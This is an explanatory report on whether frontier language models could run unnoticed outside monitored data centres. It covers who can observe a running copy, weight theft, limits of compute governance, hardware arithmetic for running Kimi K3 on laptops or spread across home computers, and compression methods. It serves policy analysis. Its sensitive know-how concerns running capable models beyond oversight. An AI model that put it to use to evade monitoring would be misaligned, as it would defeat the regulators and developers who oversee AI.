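# Whether frontier AI models could run unnoticed on edge, embedded and isolated hardware

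## What does it mean for a model to run unnoticed?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they then hold what the model has learned. Engineers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is a file of 70 billion numbers. Inference means using the finished model. A computer combines the weights with the user's text to produce new text one token at a time. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word.

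Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running one copy takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". The training facility is therefore hard to overlook, but the model it produces is a file that a much smaller machine can use.

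Developers choose whether to share that file. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Customers send text and get text back through an app or an API, an interface that other programs can call. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. He counts the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families as open-weight and contrasts them with Claude and GPT, which their developers offer only through an API. Someone can run an open-weight model without the training data and code, although these matter for rebuilding or studying it.

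### Why a copy needs no permission

Nothing in an ordinary weights file checks who is using it, and freely available software can run it with or without a network connection. Open weights do come with licences, some of which set real conditions. Lambert's examples include a separate agreement for inference businesses above $20 million in revenue and a security review for companies above $10 billion. But a licence is a contract, and Lambert notes that the courts have not tested many of these terms. Breaking one may expose the user to a lawsuit, but it does not stop the model from running. The terms for Google's older Gemma models reserve a right to restrict use remotely, though it is hard to see how Google would do this on a disconnected machine.

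A developer also cannot take back a published model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this deters many casual misusers. But a determined person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or saved to disk.

A developer who wants to keep control of a model has to build that control in before the weights leave its systems. It can make the local installation depend on something outside it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed framework for distributed inference, lists several such dependencies: remote authentication, decryption keys held by a third party, usage data sent back to the supplier, and a control service that must be reachable for the model to work. The developer can also lock the weights inside the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes DistilLock, which runs a proprietary model in a protected enclave, a sealed-off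 region of the user's own device, so the user can use the model but can't read its weights. Both methods protect only the copies the developer secured this way, not an unprotected file that has already escaped.

### Unnoticed by whom?

A lawyer might run an open-weight model on her office desktop to keep her clients' secrets out of a technology company's logs. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) lists confidentiality as a leading reason to run models locally, along with lower cost and the ability to work offline. The lawyer is not hiding anything, but five parties in very different positions might still have an interest in knowing that the model is running.

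The developer is the best informed of the five when the model is closed. It can monitor requests, filter them, ban a user or withdraw the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because copies can then run on private systems that cannot be monitored. The site that hosted the lawyer's download may have a record of the transfer, but that record would not show whether the model was used.

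A cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres, knows who its customers are and what they rent. Sastry and colleagues point out that providers already know how many hours of chip time a customer buys, on which chips, and how those chips are connected, and that checks on large customers could use this information. It is harder to tell what a customer computes. To separate AI work from other work in a data centre, the operator would have to monitor and report how its machines are used, which would clearly reduce privacy. None of these checks would cover the lawyer, because she rents no computers.

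The person running a model often owns the machine, but not when an employee uses a company server without asking or an intruder breaks in. Owners have advantages that outsiders lack. They pay the electricity bill, can see what the processors are doing, and can shut the machine down. Sastry and colleagues suggest that an owner could detect intruders by monitoring energy and compute use, and argue that removing them is then easy. It is therefore much harder to run a model without the owner noticing than without a government noticing.

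A national regulator mostly sees what the law obliges companies to report. Sokhansanj argues that AI policy has been written for models in large, visible data centres, and that finding out what people do with local models would mean monitoring personal computers, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. Ansari (2026) also describes a gap in AI policy in *Beyond Training*. Existing compute thresholds apply to training but not inference, so he rates twenty mechanisms that could govern inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. However, his ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and he treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on what the mechanisms cover.

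Finally, a foreign inspector is another state or an international body that checks whether a country keeps an agreement. These inspectors often have to work from a distance. Sastry and colleagues expect most data centres to be easy to identify in satellite imagery, but say some could be underground or inside other industrial sites. An extra desktop computer in an office block does not show up in such imagery. Identifying a data centre also reveals little about its workload, because most large data centres hold general-purpose machines rather than AI supercomputers.

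No one but the lawyer therefore sees her model, though she has done nothing to hide it. Sokhansanj calls local models "invisible" to regulators, which is accurate for routine oversight, but an investigator with a warrant could find the model on her desktop in minutes. A model that goes unnoticed because no one checks may be easy to find in a deliberate search, so evidence that it goes unnoticed does not establish that it would stay hidden if someone looked for it.

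### How the weights arrive

Before any of this matters, the weights have to reach the machine. They can do so by publication, by licensed installation on a customer's premises, or by theft and other copying without permission. (Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, transfers some of the ability without moving the file.)

The easiest way to obtain a near-frontier model is to download one whose weights have been published. Since 2023, the strongest models in AISI's cyber tests have consistently been closed, but the gap is modest. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying this result to other abilities and against assuming that open models will soon match the large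 jumps in cyber skill that two closed models showed in April 2026. General rankings also suggest that the gap is small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth worldwide on one widely used index at its release in July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Anyone with a suitable machine can lawfully run such a model without telling anyone, except as the licence requires.

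Licensed installation lets a customer, such as a bank or a ministry, run a closed frontier model inside its own administrative boundary, but only if the developer agrees to sell the model that way. Regulators and foreign inspectors may not know about the installation. The developer does know, if only because it signed the contract, and it may keep some technical control through the dependencies that *DICOMPUTE* lists. A model in the customer's own building can still stop working if a server abroad does not authenticate it.

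Theft is the only way a closed model could end up on a machine against its developer's will, and in principle even models that no one outside the company has used could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet, and a victim might too. The report also describes security as uneven. Some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, others make no public commitment, and research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Theft is therefore plausible, but there is no public case from which to judge how often it succeeds.

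### Why policy turned to computing power

If copies are this hard to follow, a government that wants to oversee AI needs to control something else. The fullest case for controlling computing power, or compute, is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. It starts from the technical ingredients of an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is public, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper derives four properties from this difference that make compute a promising point of control.

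Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs buildings and power on an industrial scale. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and capacity that one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips, and chip makers specify how many operations per second each chip performs and how fast it exchanges data. It also comes from a concentrated supply chain, so a rule that binds a few firms can reach most of the world's supply. When the paper was written, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines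 that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

All four arguments concern large clusters of data-centre chips, as the paper acknowledges. It defines "AI chips" as high-end, data-centre-grade products, which it estimates made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. It advises governments to exempt consumer-scale computing from their rules, mainly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. It also acknowledges that individual copies of a model need so little compute that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult, and it rates trained models low on detectability and compute high. The case for controlling compute was largely a case for acting before such copies exist. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that many of these measures depend on the authorities knowing where the large clusters are. He doubts that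 even training will always need such clusters, because methods for spreading it across scattered hardware have improved.

The four properties still apply to inference, but they weaken as the deployment shrinks. A company serving millions of people still needs thousands of chips in data centres, and those remain as visible as ever. For smaller deployments, how far the properties weaken depends on the hardware. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected that the chips in smartphones and similar devices would not be suited to running the most powerful models. Whether that still holds, and for which devices, is an empirical question.

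Any claim that frontier AI could run unnoticed has to specify which model would run, on which machine, at what speed, and who would not notice it. A model small enough for a phone may go unnoticed by everyone except the phone's owner, but be too weak for anyone to worry about. A near-frontier model may fit on a machine that one person can buy, but produce text too slowly for the work that would make it dangerous or useful. A licensed copy on a ministry's sealed server may be unknown to every foreign government, while its developer has the serial numbers on file.

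## What does a machine need to run a large model?

A machine that runs a language model needs enough memory to hold the weights, so memory capacity mostly determines which models fit. It also needs enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory, to read the weights quickly. Bandwidth mostly determines how fast the model generates text. The arithmetic speed that chip makers advertise matters less when the machine serves one person, although it still determines how long the model takes to process a long prompt.

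### Memory

The weights take up a fixed amount of space:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* that this is more than the 80 GB available on an Nvidia A100 or H100, both data-centre chips. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, reduces the total to 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter but loses some accuracy.

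The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. To produce a token, it looks back at the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In each layer (one of the processing steps that the model applies in sequence), every token leaves behind two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is the information they receive. Software keeps these lists in memory because recomputing them for the whole text at every step would be very slow. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this key-value cache for one user:

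cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value. Heads are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side, and the head size is how many numbers each one stores. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, so at two bytes per number each token adds about 328 KB. A text of 4,000 tokens therefore takes 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 takes 43 GB. Older designs needed much more memory. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 key-value heads, and Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token text would need a 618 GB cache, compared with 350 GB for the weights. Designers have since reduced the cache by letting heads share keys and values, or by compressing them.

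Finally, the operating system and the inference software need some memory. *Tried running Kimi K3 2.8T on a single DGX Spark* describes a test on a small Nvidia desktop computer with about 130 GB of usable memory. A 116 GB model ran with a short text, but Morishige, who ran the test, judged that the next size up, 128 GB, would leave too little space for the cache. So a machine needs roughly a tenth more memory than the weights take up, and considerably more for long texts.

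### Speed

A model handles a request in two phases. It reads the prompt, which engineers call prefill, and then writes the answer token by token, which they call decode. During prefill the whole prompt is already there, so the processor can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to many tokens. During decode each token depends on the one before. The processor has to go through all the weights that one token needs, and then start again for the next. For a single user this puts a ceiling on writing speed:

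tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how fast a 7-billion-parameter model can run on an Nvidia A100. The weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits and the chip reads 2,039 GB per second from memory, so the model can generate at most about 145 tokens per second.

The same chip can do 312 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or about 150 for every byte it reads. Decoding uses about one operation per byte, since each two-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, each weight takes part in 1,000 times as many operations per fetch, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Patel and Singh express this as a "roofline", in which the achievable speed is the smaller of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and its bandwidth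 times the operations per byte. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decoding needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

A computer with modest processing power but large, fast memory can generate text for one user about as fast as a dedicated AI chip with the same memory bandwidth. It will take longer to process a long document before it starts responding.

### Kimi K3 as a worked example

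Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that ranked near the top of one index in July 2026, illustrates these formulas near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, reports 2.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design. Almost all of them are in sub-networks called experts. Each layer except one has 896 experts, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. Two further experts per layer, the attention weights and a few other parts are used for every token. In total, 104 billion parameters are active per token, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The machine still needs access to the other 2.7 trillion, because the next token may need different experts.

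K3's cache is small for a model of its size. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), compresses all earlier keys and values into a state of fixed size. The other 24 keep a cache that grows with the text, but they store it in compressed form. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the team behind a widely used inference program, puts the growth at about 27 KB per token. A text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, would need about 27 GB. By the formula above, Llama 3 70B would need about 340 GB for the same length, though it has a fortieth of the parameters. Long texts used to be a serious obstacle for small machines, but almost all of the difficulty of running K3 comes from the size of its weights.

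The weights come as 1.56 TB of files (some pages say 1.42 TB because they count in binary units), an average of about 0.56 bytes per parameter. Multiplying this average by the 104 billion active parameters gives 58 GB per token, which badly underestimates how much the processor reads because the weights are stored in two formats. Moonshot stores the 896 selectable experts in about 4 bits per weight but leaves the parts that every token uses uncompressed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications, lists these parts, which include attention, the two shared experts and the output layer.

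A better estimate counts the two groups separately. One selectable expert has about 33 million weights. Each token uses 16 of these experts in each of 92 layers, or 49 billion weights. These take up 26 GB at 4.25 bits each, including the scaling factors that the format requires. The remaining 55 billion active weights take up 111 GB at 16 bits each. The processor therefore reads about 137 GB per token, more than twice the shortcut estimate. Applying the same method to all 896 experts in each layer gives a total model size of 1.56 TB, which matches the size of the download.

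A machine that could hold all of this in memory and read it at 1.2 TB per second would generate at most about 9 tokens a second, compared with the 20 estimated by the shortcut. A long task in which the model writes one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, would therefore take at least 32 hours instead of 14. This is slow but usable for work that can run over a weekend. Reading the prompt would be less of a problem. Each prompt token takes about two operations per active parameter, so at 50 trillion operations a second the machine would read a 100,000-token document in around seven minutes.

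Real systems usually fall short of the ceiling. When LMSYS first got K3 working, one user received 44 tokens a second. Better software raised this to about 113, mostly by merging small steps and cutting the time chips spent waiting for each other.

Speculative decoding can also produce several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a short prompt. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another inference program, reports an increase from 118 to 370 tokens a second for one user on 16 data-centre chips. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for coding but only 2.6 for creative writing. A machine limited by bandwidth would probably gain less, because the eight tokens checked in one pass may each need different experts, and the machine could have to read up to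 318 GB per pass. With 4.7 tokens accepted, that is 67 GB per token, which would give about twice the normal speed.

### Running a model from storage

A machine with less than 1.56 TB of memory can still run K3 by reading weights from its solid-state drive as it needs them, but drives are much slower than memory. If the machine has room to keep the 111 GB of weights that every token uses in memory, it only has to read the 26 GB of selected experts from the drive. At 7 GB per second, this takes just under four seconds per token. A machine that keeps nothing in memory between tokens has to read all 137 GB each time, which takes about 20 seconds per token, or more than seven months for a million tokens.

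Hobbyists and small companies have built software that works this way. *The WASTE inference engine* (Bambini) describes running K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The program compresses the always-used weights to fit in memory and the experts to three bits per weight. Each token then requires about 17 GB of expert data, and the laptop's drive delivers 12.78 GB per second. When asked for the capital of Italy, the model took 49 seconds to produce a 16-token answer, or about 0.33 tokens per second. Morishige used a different program to run a more heavily compressed, 635 GB version of K3 on his Nvidia desktop. He got 0.70 tokens per second but found the text "somewhat thin". Willison (2026) reports that another developer ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

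Extra memory can help such a machine by caching recently used experts, which reduces reads from the drive. But Bambini found almost no benefit until the cache could hold everything that one token needs, and making it much larger slowed the laptop down because the operating system ran short of memory. Morishige found a similar threshold by testing larger versions of GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model. The 211 GB and 262 GB versions both ran at about 2.1 tokens a second, but the 434 GB version ran at 1.1 because the most frequently used experts no longer fitted in the cache.

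Streaming performs worst on prompts. Prompt tokens normally share each reading of the weights, but in K3 they select different experts, so the drive has to supply many more experts. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page for the model, a reviewer of Bambini's program cites a prompt speed of 0.47 tokens a second, hardly faster than the program generates text. At that rate, it would take about six hours to read a 10,000-token document before starting to answer.

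The table shows how long K3 would take to write a million tokens in each set-up. The measured speeds come from short runs, so the times are extrapolations.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Time for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 data-centre chips with speculative decoding, measured by vLLM | 370 | 45 minutes |
| 8 data-centre chips, measured by vLLM | 111 | 2.5 hours |
| All weights in memory at 1.2 TB/s, calculated ceiling | 9 | 32 hours |
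| Nvidia desktop, heavily compressed model on its drive, measured by Morishige | 0.70 | 17 days |
| 64 GB laptop, compressed model on its drive, measured by Bambini | 0.32 | 36 days |
| All weights from a 7 GB/s drive, nothing kept in memory, calculated | 0.05 | 7 months |

A machine with too little memory can still run a large model, but too slowly for most of the work people would want a frontier model to do. K3 adds to the delay because it always writes out its reasoning before it answers. If that reasoning runs to 5,000 tokens, the laptop needs more than four hours to begin the answer.

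### One user or thousands

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, joined by very fast links, and gives efficiency as the reason. According to vLLM, K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which fit in a single server, or 16 of the older B200. These requirements are for ordinary high-speed serving, and the laptop shows that much less hardware is enough for someone willing to wait.

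Companies need more hardware because they serve many people at once, which also makes serving each person cheaper. Once a processor has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every user who needs it at that moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, users share only some of the weights. If 64 users each need one token and the router spreads its choices evenly, their tokens will together use about two-thirds of the experts in each layer. The system then reads roughly 1.1 TB to produce 64 tokens, which is eight times what it would read to produce one, so each token requires an eighth as much reading.

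But no single chip can read 1.1 TB quickly, so a provider spreads the experts over dozens of chips. Each chip reads only its own share, and the chips exchange results over the fast links. Every user also needs a separate key-value cache. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a modelling study from Nvidia, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate that the cache for one user with a 64,000-token text takes up 15.75 GB on Llama 3 405B. For 32 such users, the caches take up 504 GB, more than the model's weights. With many users, LMSYS reached a combined 2,633 tokens a second per chip for K3 in a set-up tuned for total output. A single user got about 113 tokens a second from a whole group of chips, or about 423 with speculative decoding.

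The hardware a provider buys is therefore a poor guide to what one determined user needs. Someone who wants a single copy for private use doesn't need the 64 chips or thousands of customers to pay for them, but will spend far more on hardware and electricity for each token.

### Splitting a model over several machines

A model too large for one machine can be split across several. There are two basic ways to split it, and slow connections between the machines affect them very differently.

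In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers. The first machine processes a token and sends the result to the second, which continues the work. This combines the machines' memory but does not generate a single user's tokens any faster, because only one machine works on each token at a time. With many users, or a long prompt cut into pieces, all the machines can be busy at once. LMSYS found that when K3 read long prompts this way, 91% of the data transfer time overlapped with other work.

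In tensor parallelism, the machines divide each layer between them and work on it together. Their bandwidths add up, so one user's answer does get faster. The price is that the machines must stop and combine their results several times in every layer. Davies and colleagues assume three such stops per layer and write the total delay for each token as:

delay = time per stop × stops per layer × layers + time per handover × pipeline stages

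K3 has 93 layers, so it makes 279 stops per token. Davies and colleagues assume that each stop takes 1.5 microseconds when a data centre uses more than 16 chips, which adds 0.4 milliseconds per token. Even this delay is noticeable at high speeds. In vLLM's tests, doubling the number of chips from 8 to 16 raised one user's speed only from 111 to 118 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that a stop should take about one microsecond, because longer waits waste the bandwidth that the extra chips provide.

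Home internet connections are thousands of times slower to respond. If we assume a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between two homes, 279 stops take 5.6 seconds per token, and a million tokens would take over two months even if the computation were instant. More megabits per second would barely help, because the messages are small and most of the time is spent waiting for them to arrive.

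This delay slows pipeline parallelism much less, which is why Petals, a volunteer project begun in 2022, used it to run large models across people's own computers. Eight homes would need only eight handovers per token, which would take 0.16 seconds at the same assumed delay and allow at most about six tokens a second. However, each home would have to hold nearly 200 GB of K3's weights. With 32 GB per computer, the model would need about 50 homes, and the handovers alone would take one second per token. The computers would also take turns reading their shares of the 137 GB, which adds 1.4 seconds if each reads 100 GB per second. Each token would therefore take about 2.4 seconds, only slightly less than on Bambini's single laptop, although the 50 computers would run the model without his extra compression.

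## How far can a model be compressed before it loses ability?

The laptop and the small desktop that ran Kimi K3 in Bambini's and Morishige's tests both used compressed copies of the model. Engineers can compress a finished model by quantizing it or by deleting parts of the network. With either method, the loss of ability is harder to measure than the reduction in file size.

### Rounding a group of weights

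Four bits can encode 16 values, and a simple scheme for compressing the weights of a 16-bit model uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group of eight is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result and stores it as a four-bit code. To use the weights again, it multiplies the codes by the scale.

| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.57 | 0.03 |
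|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit code | 7 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Restored from 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Restored from 2 bits | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error at four bits is about 0.025, or 6.6% of the typical size of the weights. At two bits the only available values are −1, 0 and 1, so five of the eight weights become zero and the error rises to 49%.

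Storing a 16-bit scale for every eight weights adds two bits per weight, so real formats share each scale among more weights. In MXFP4, the format of K3's experts, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight in total. MXFP4's codes stand for unevenly spaced values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign), which gives small weights finer steps. Sharing a scale reduces precision when one weight is much larger than the others. If the first weight above were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0, and six of the other seven would round to zero.

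### What better methods add

Some rounding errors matter more than others, because some weights multiply much larger inputs. Engineers find these weights by running the model on sample text, called calibration data. GPTQ, from 2022, uses the data to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the error from those it has already rounded. AWQ, from 2023, rescales the most important weights so that rounding distorts them less.

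Which abilities survive compression depends on the calibration data. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) calibrates on sessions in which the original model works as a coding agent, and counts errors only in the text the model writes, not in the long files and tool outputs it reads. An early 2-bit version tuned on coding sessions alone scored 77.3% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. Adding general text to the data raised the 2-bit version's score to 86.0%.

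Engineers also give sensitive parts of the model more bits. In the compressed K3 in qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the selectable experts have about 1.6 bits per weight, attention about four and the shared experts about five. The router keeps 32 bits, since an error there sends a token to the wrong expert. Such choices can matter more than file size. In *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed open-weight models, compares its own 594 GB file with a 619 GB file from another source. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.6 for Unsloth's file and 54.6 for the larger one.

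A developer can go further and train the model for low precision. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the training software updates a more precise copy, so the model learns to work despite the rounding. BitNet, a research project begun in 2023, used this method to train models with weights of about one bit. Large developers now use four bits. Google released a 4-bit version of its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that scored 67.07% on a general knowledge test in Unsloth's replication, against 67.15% for the 16-bit version. Moonshot used quantization-aware training for K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to qtum.

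### Kimi K3 at four sizes

Unsloth measured how closely its compressed K3 files match the original. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Agreement is how often the compressed model and the original assign the highest probability to the same next token. Bits per parameter is the file size in bits divided by K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

| File size | Bits per parameter | Perplexity | Agreement on next token |
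|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (original precision) | 4.5 | 1.458 | 100% |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.736 | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.127 | 84.1% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.579 | 78.9% |

The smallest file, which Unsloth calls "1-bit", averages 1.7 bits per weight. The experts take 1.56 bits per weight. For every eight weights, the format stores an 11-bit index to one of 2,048 patterns, and the scales account for the rest of the 1.56 bits. The parts outside the experts take about eight bits per weight, which raises the average.

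The inverse of perplexity is the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave the correct next token. It was 69% for the original, 58% for the 861 GB file and 39% for the 594 GB file. Perplexity also depends on the test text, so results from different tests are not comparable. On Wikipedia articles, qtum measured a perplexity of 1.88 for the same 594 GB file, against 1.35 for the original.

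Compression also reduces how much data the processor reads for each token, but by less than the file sizes suggest, because the experts shrink most and the processor reads only a few of them per token. By the method used earlier for the full model, the processor would read about 68 GB per token with the 594 GB file instead of 137 GB, which would roughly double K3's speed ceiling. The model may not run faster in practice, however. When qtum compressed the non-expert parts from eight bits to about four, the model slowed from 11.5 to 6.8 tokens a second on the same server, because unpacking the weights took more work.

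### Agreement is not task success

At 79% agreement, the compressed model's first choice differs from the original's about once every five tokens. Many differences are harmless, since two words or variable names may work equally well, but others change the rest of the answer. Unsloth compared 32-token outputs from the original and compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. A heavily compressed version that agreed on 77% of single tokens scored only about 8% on this longer comparison. Unsloth warned users of such files about endless loops and failed tool calls, and recommended them only for short factual questions.

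Errors have more chances to build up in long tasks. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks, an agent makes about 150 tool calls per task on average. If each call had a 99% chance of being right and no mistake could be repaired, the agent would finish 22% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it would finish 47%. Real agents do repair mistakes, so testing is the only way to find out how much compression lowers their success rate.

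Kim collected such tests for Qwen3.8-27B. For each compressed file, the table gives the number of DeepSWE tasks solved and the score on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both as a share of the 16-bit original's result. Kim tested the NariQ files, and the other results come from Unsloth, which used different agent software.

| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
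| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

Short tests miss most of the damage from compression. The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file scored within a point of the original on competition mathematics but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. NariQ's results suggest that much of the loss at three bits comes from the compression method rather than the number of bits. Kim, whose company makes NariQ, ran each DeepSWE task only once, so the small leads over the original are noise, but the drop at two bits is larger than the noise.

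Compressing a model to four bits usually does little damage, but the loss depends on the task and the model. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit agents lost 1% to 3% on workflow and tool-use tests but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss in four coding agents. But the best of them solved only 14% of the problems even at full precision, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. Compression also changed how the smallest model solved problems. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running code. When compressed with AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it.

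*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a final score can hide damage from compression. The researchers tested agents that resolve customers' requests by calling tools, on a benchmark that ends an attempt after ten failed calls. For Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks, quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the share of calls that went to nonexistent tools from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit model scored 17 points lower. Qwen-3.6 models rarely called nonexistent tools at 16 bits and hardly did so more often at 4 bits. Quantization mostly amplified weaknesses the model already had, and it did the most harm when the agent had few chances to try again.

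Neither Unsloth nor qtum reports agent benchmarks for the compressed K3 files. The 594 GB file has 1.7 bits per parameter, fewer than anything in Kim's table. That suggests it would perform poorly, but K3 is about 100 times larger than Kim's model, and larger models may tolerate more compression. In November 2026 Unsloth reported that a "1-bit" file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE and one of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0%, so some files with that label can do long coding tasks. But the label doesn't give the actual number of bits per parameter. The sizes in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* work out at 3.3 bits per parameter for that model's "1-bit" file, nearly twice the figure for K3.

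### Models trained at four bits have less slack

Rounding a model trained at 16 bits down to four bits mostly discards detail that the model hardly uses. A model trained for four bits already lacks that detail, and training has adapted its weights to the values that remain, so further rounding removes information the model relies on.

Even moving a model to a different 4-bit format does some harm. DeepSeek trained the experts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, for MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that converting them to another common 4-bit format adds an error of about 5% to the weights. The converted file is larger than the original, but the converted model matches the original model on only 94% of tokens. A format with about two bits per weight adds an error of more than 30% and cuts agreement to 78%.

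Percentage reductions are misleading for the same reason. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* describes shrinking a 2.4-trillion-parameter model by 91%, from 4.9 TB to 397 GB, whereas the 594 GB version of K3 is only 62% smaller than the original. Most of the difference arises because Qwen published its model at 16 bits per weight, while Moonshot published K3's experts at four.

Training a model on more data may also reduce how far it can be compressed without losing ability. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, a 2025 paper, reports that the error from 4-bit precision grew with the amount of training data in models of 74 to 595 million parameters. Frontier developers train on far more data than these experiments used, but their models are also thousands of times larger, so the result may not apply to them.

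### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can also delete whole experts. The router then chooses among those that remain. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, give each expert a score:

score = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

Each expert's score is an average over only the tokens that the router sent to it, so an expert that matters a lot to a few tokens can still score highly. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring experts. With half their experts removed, Kimi K2 (an earlier, one-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot) and Qwen3-Coder-480B scored within two percentage points of the original models on code generation.

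Lasby and colleagues found that pruning experts works better than merging similar ones, which keeps something of each, when the model has to write its own answers. Earlier studies favoured merging, but they relied on perplexity and multiple-choice questions. The original router can mix two experts in different proportions for every token, but merging them fixes the proportion. The resulting error grows with how much the proportions varied and how different the experts were.

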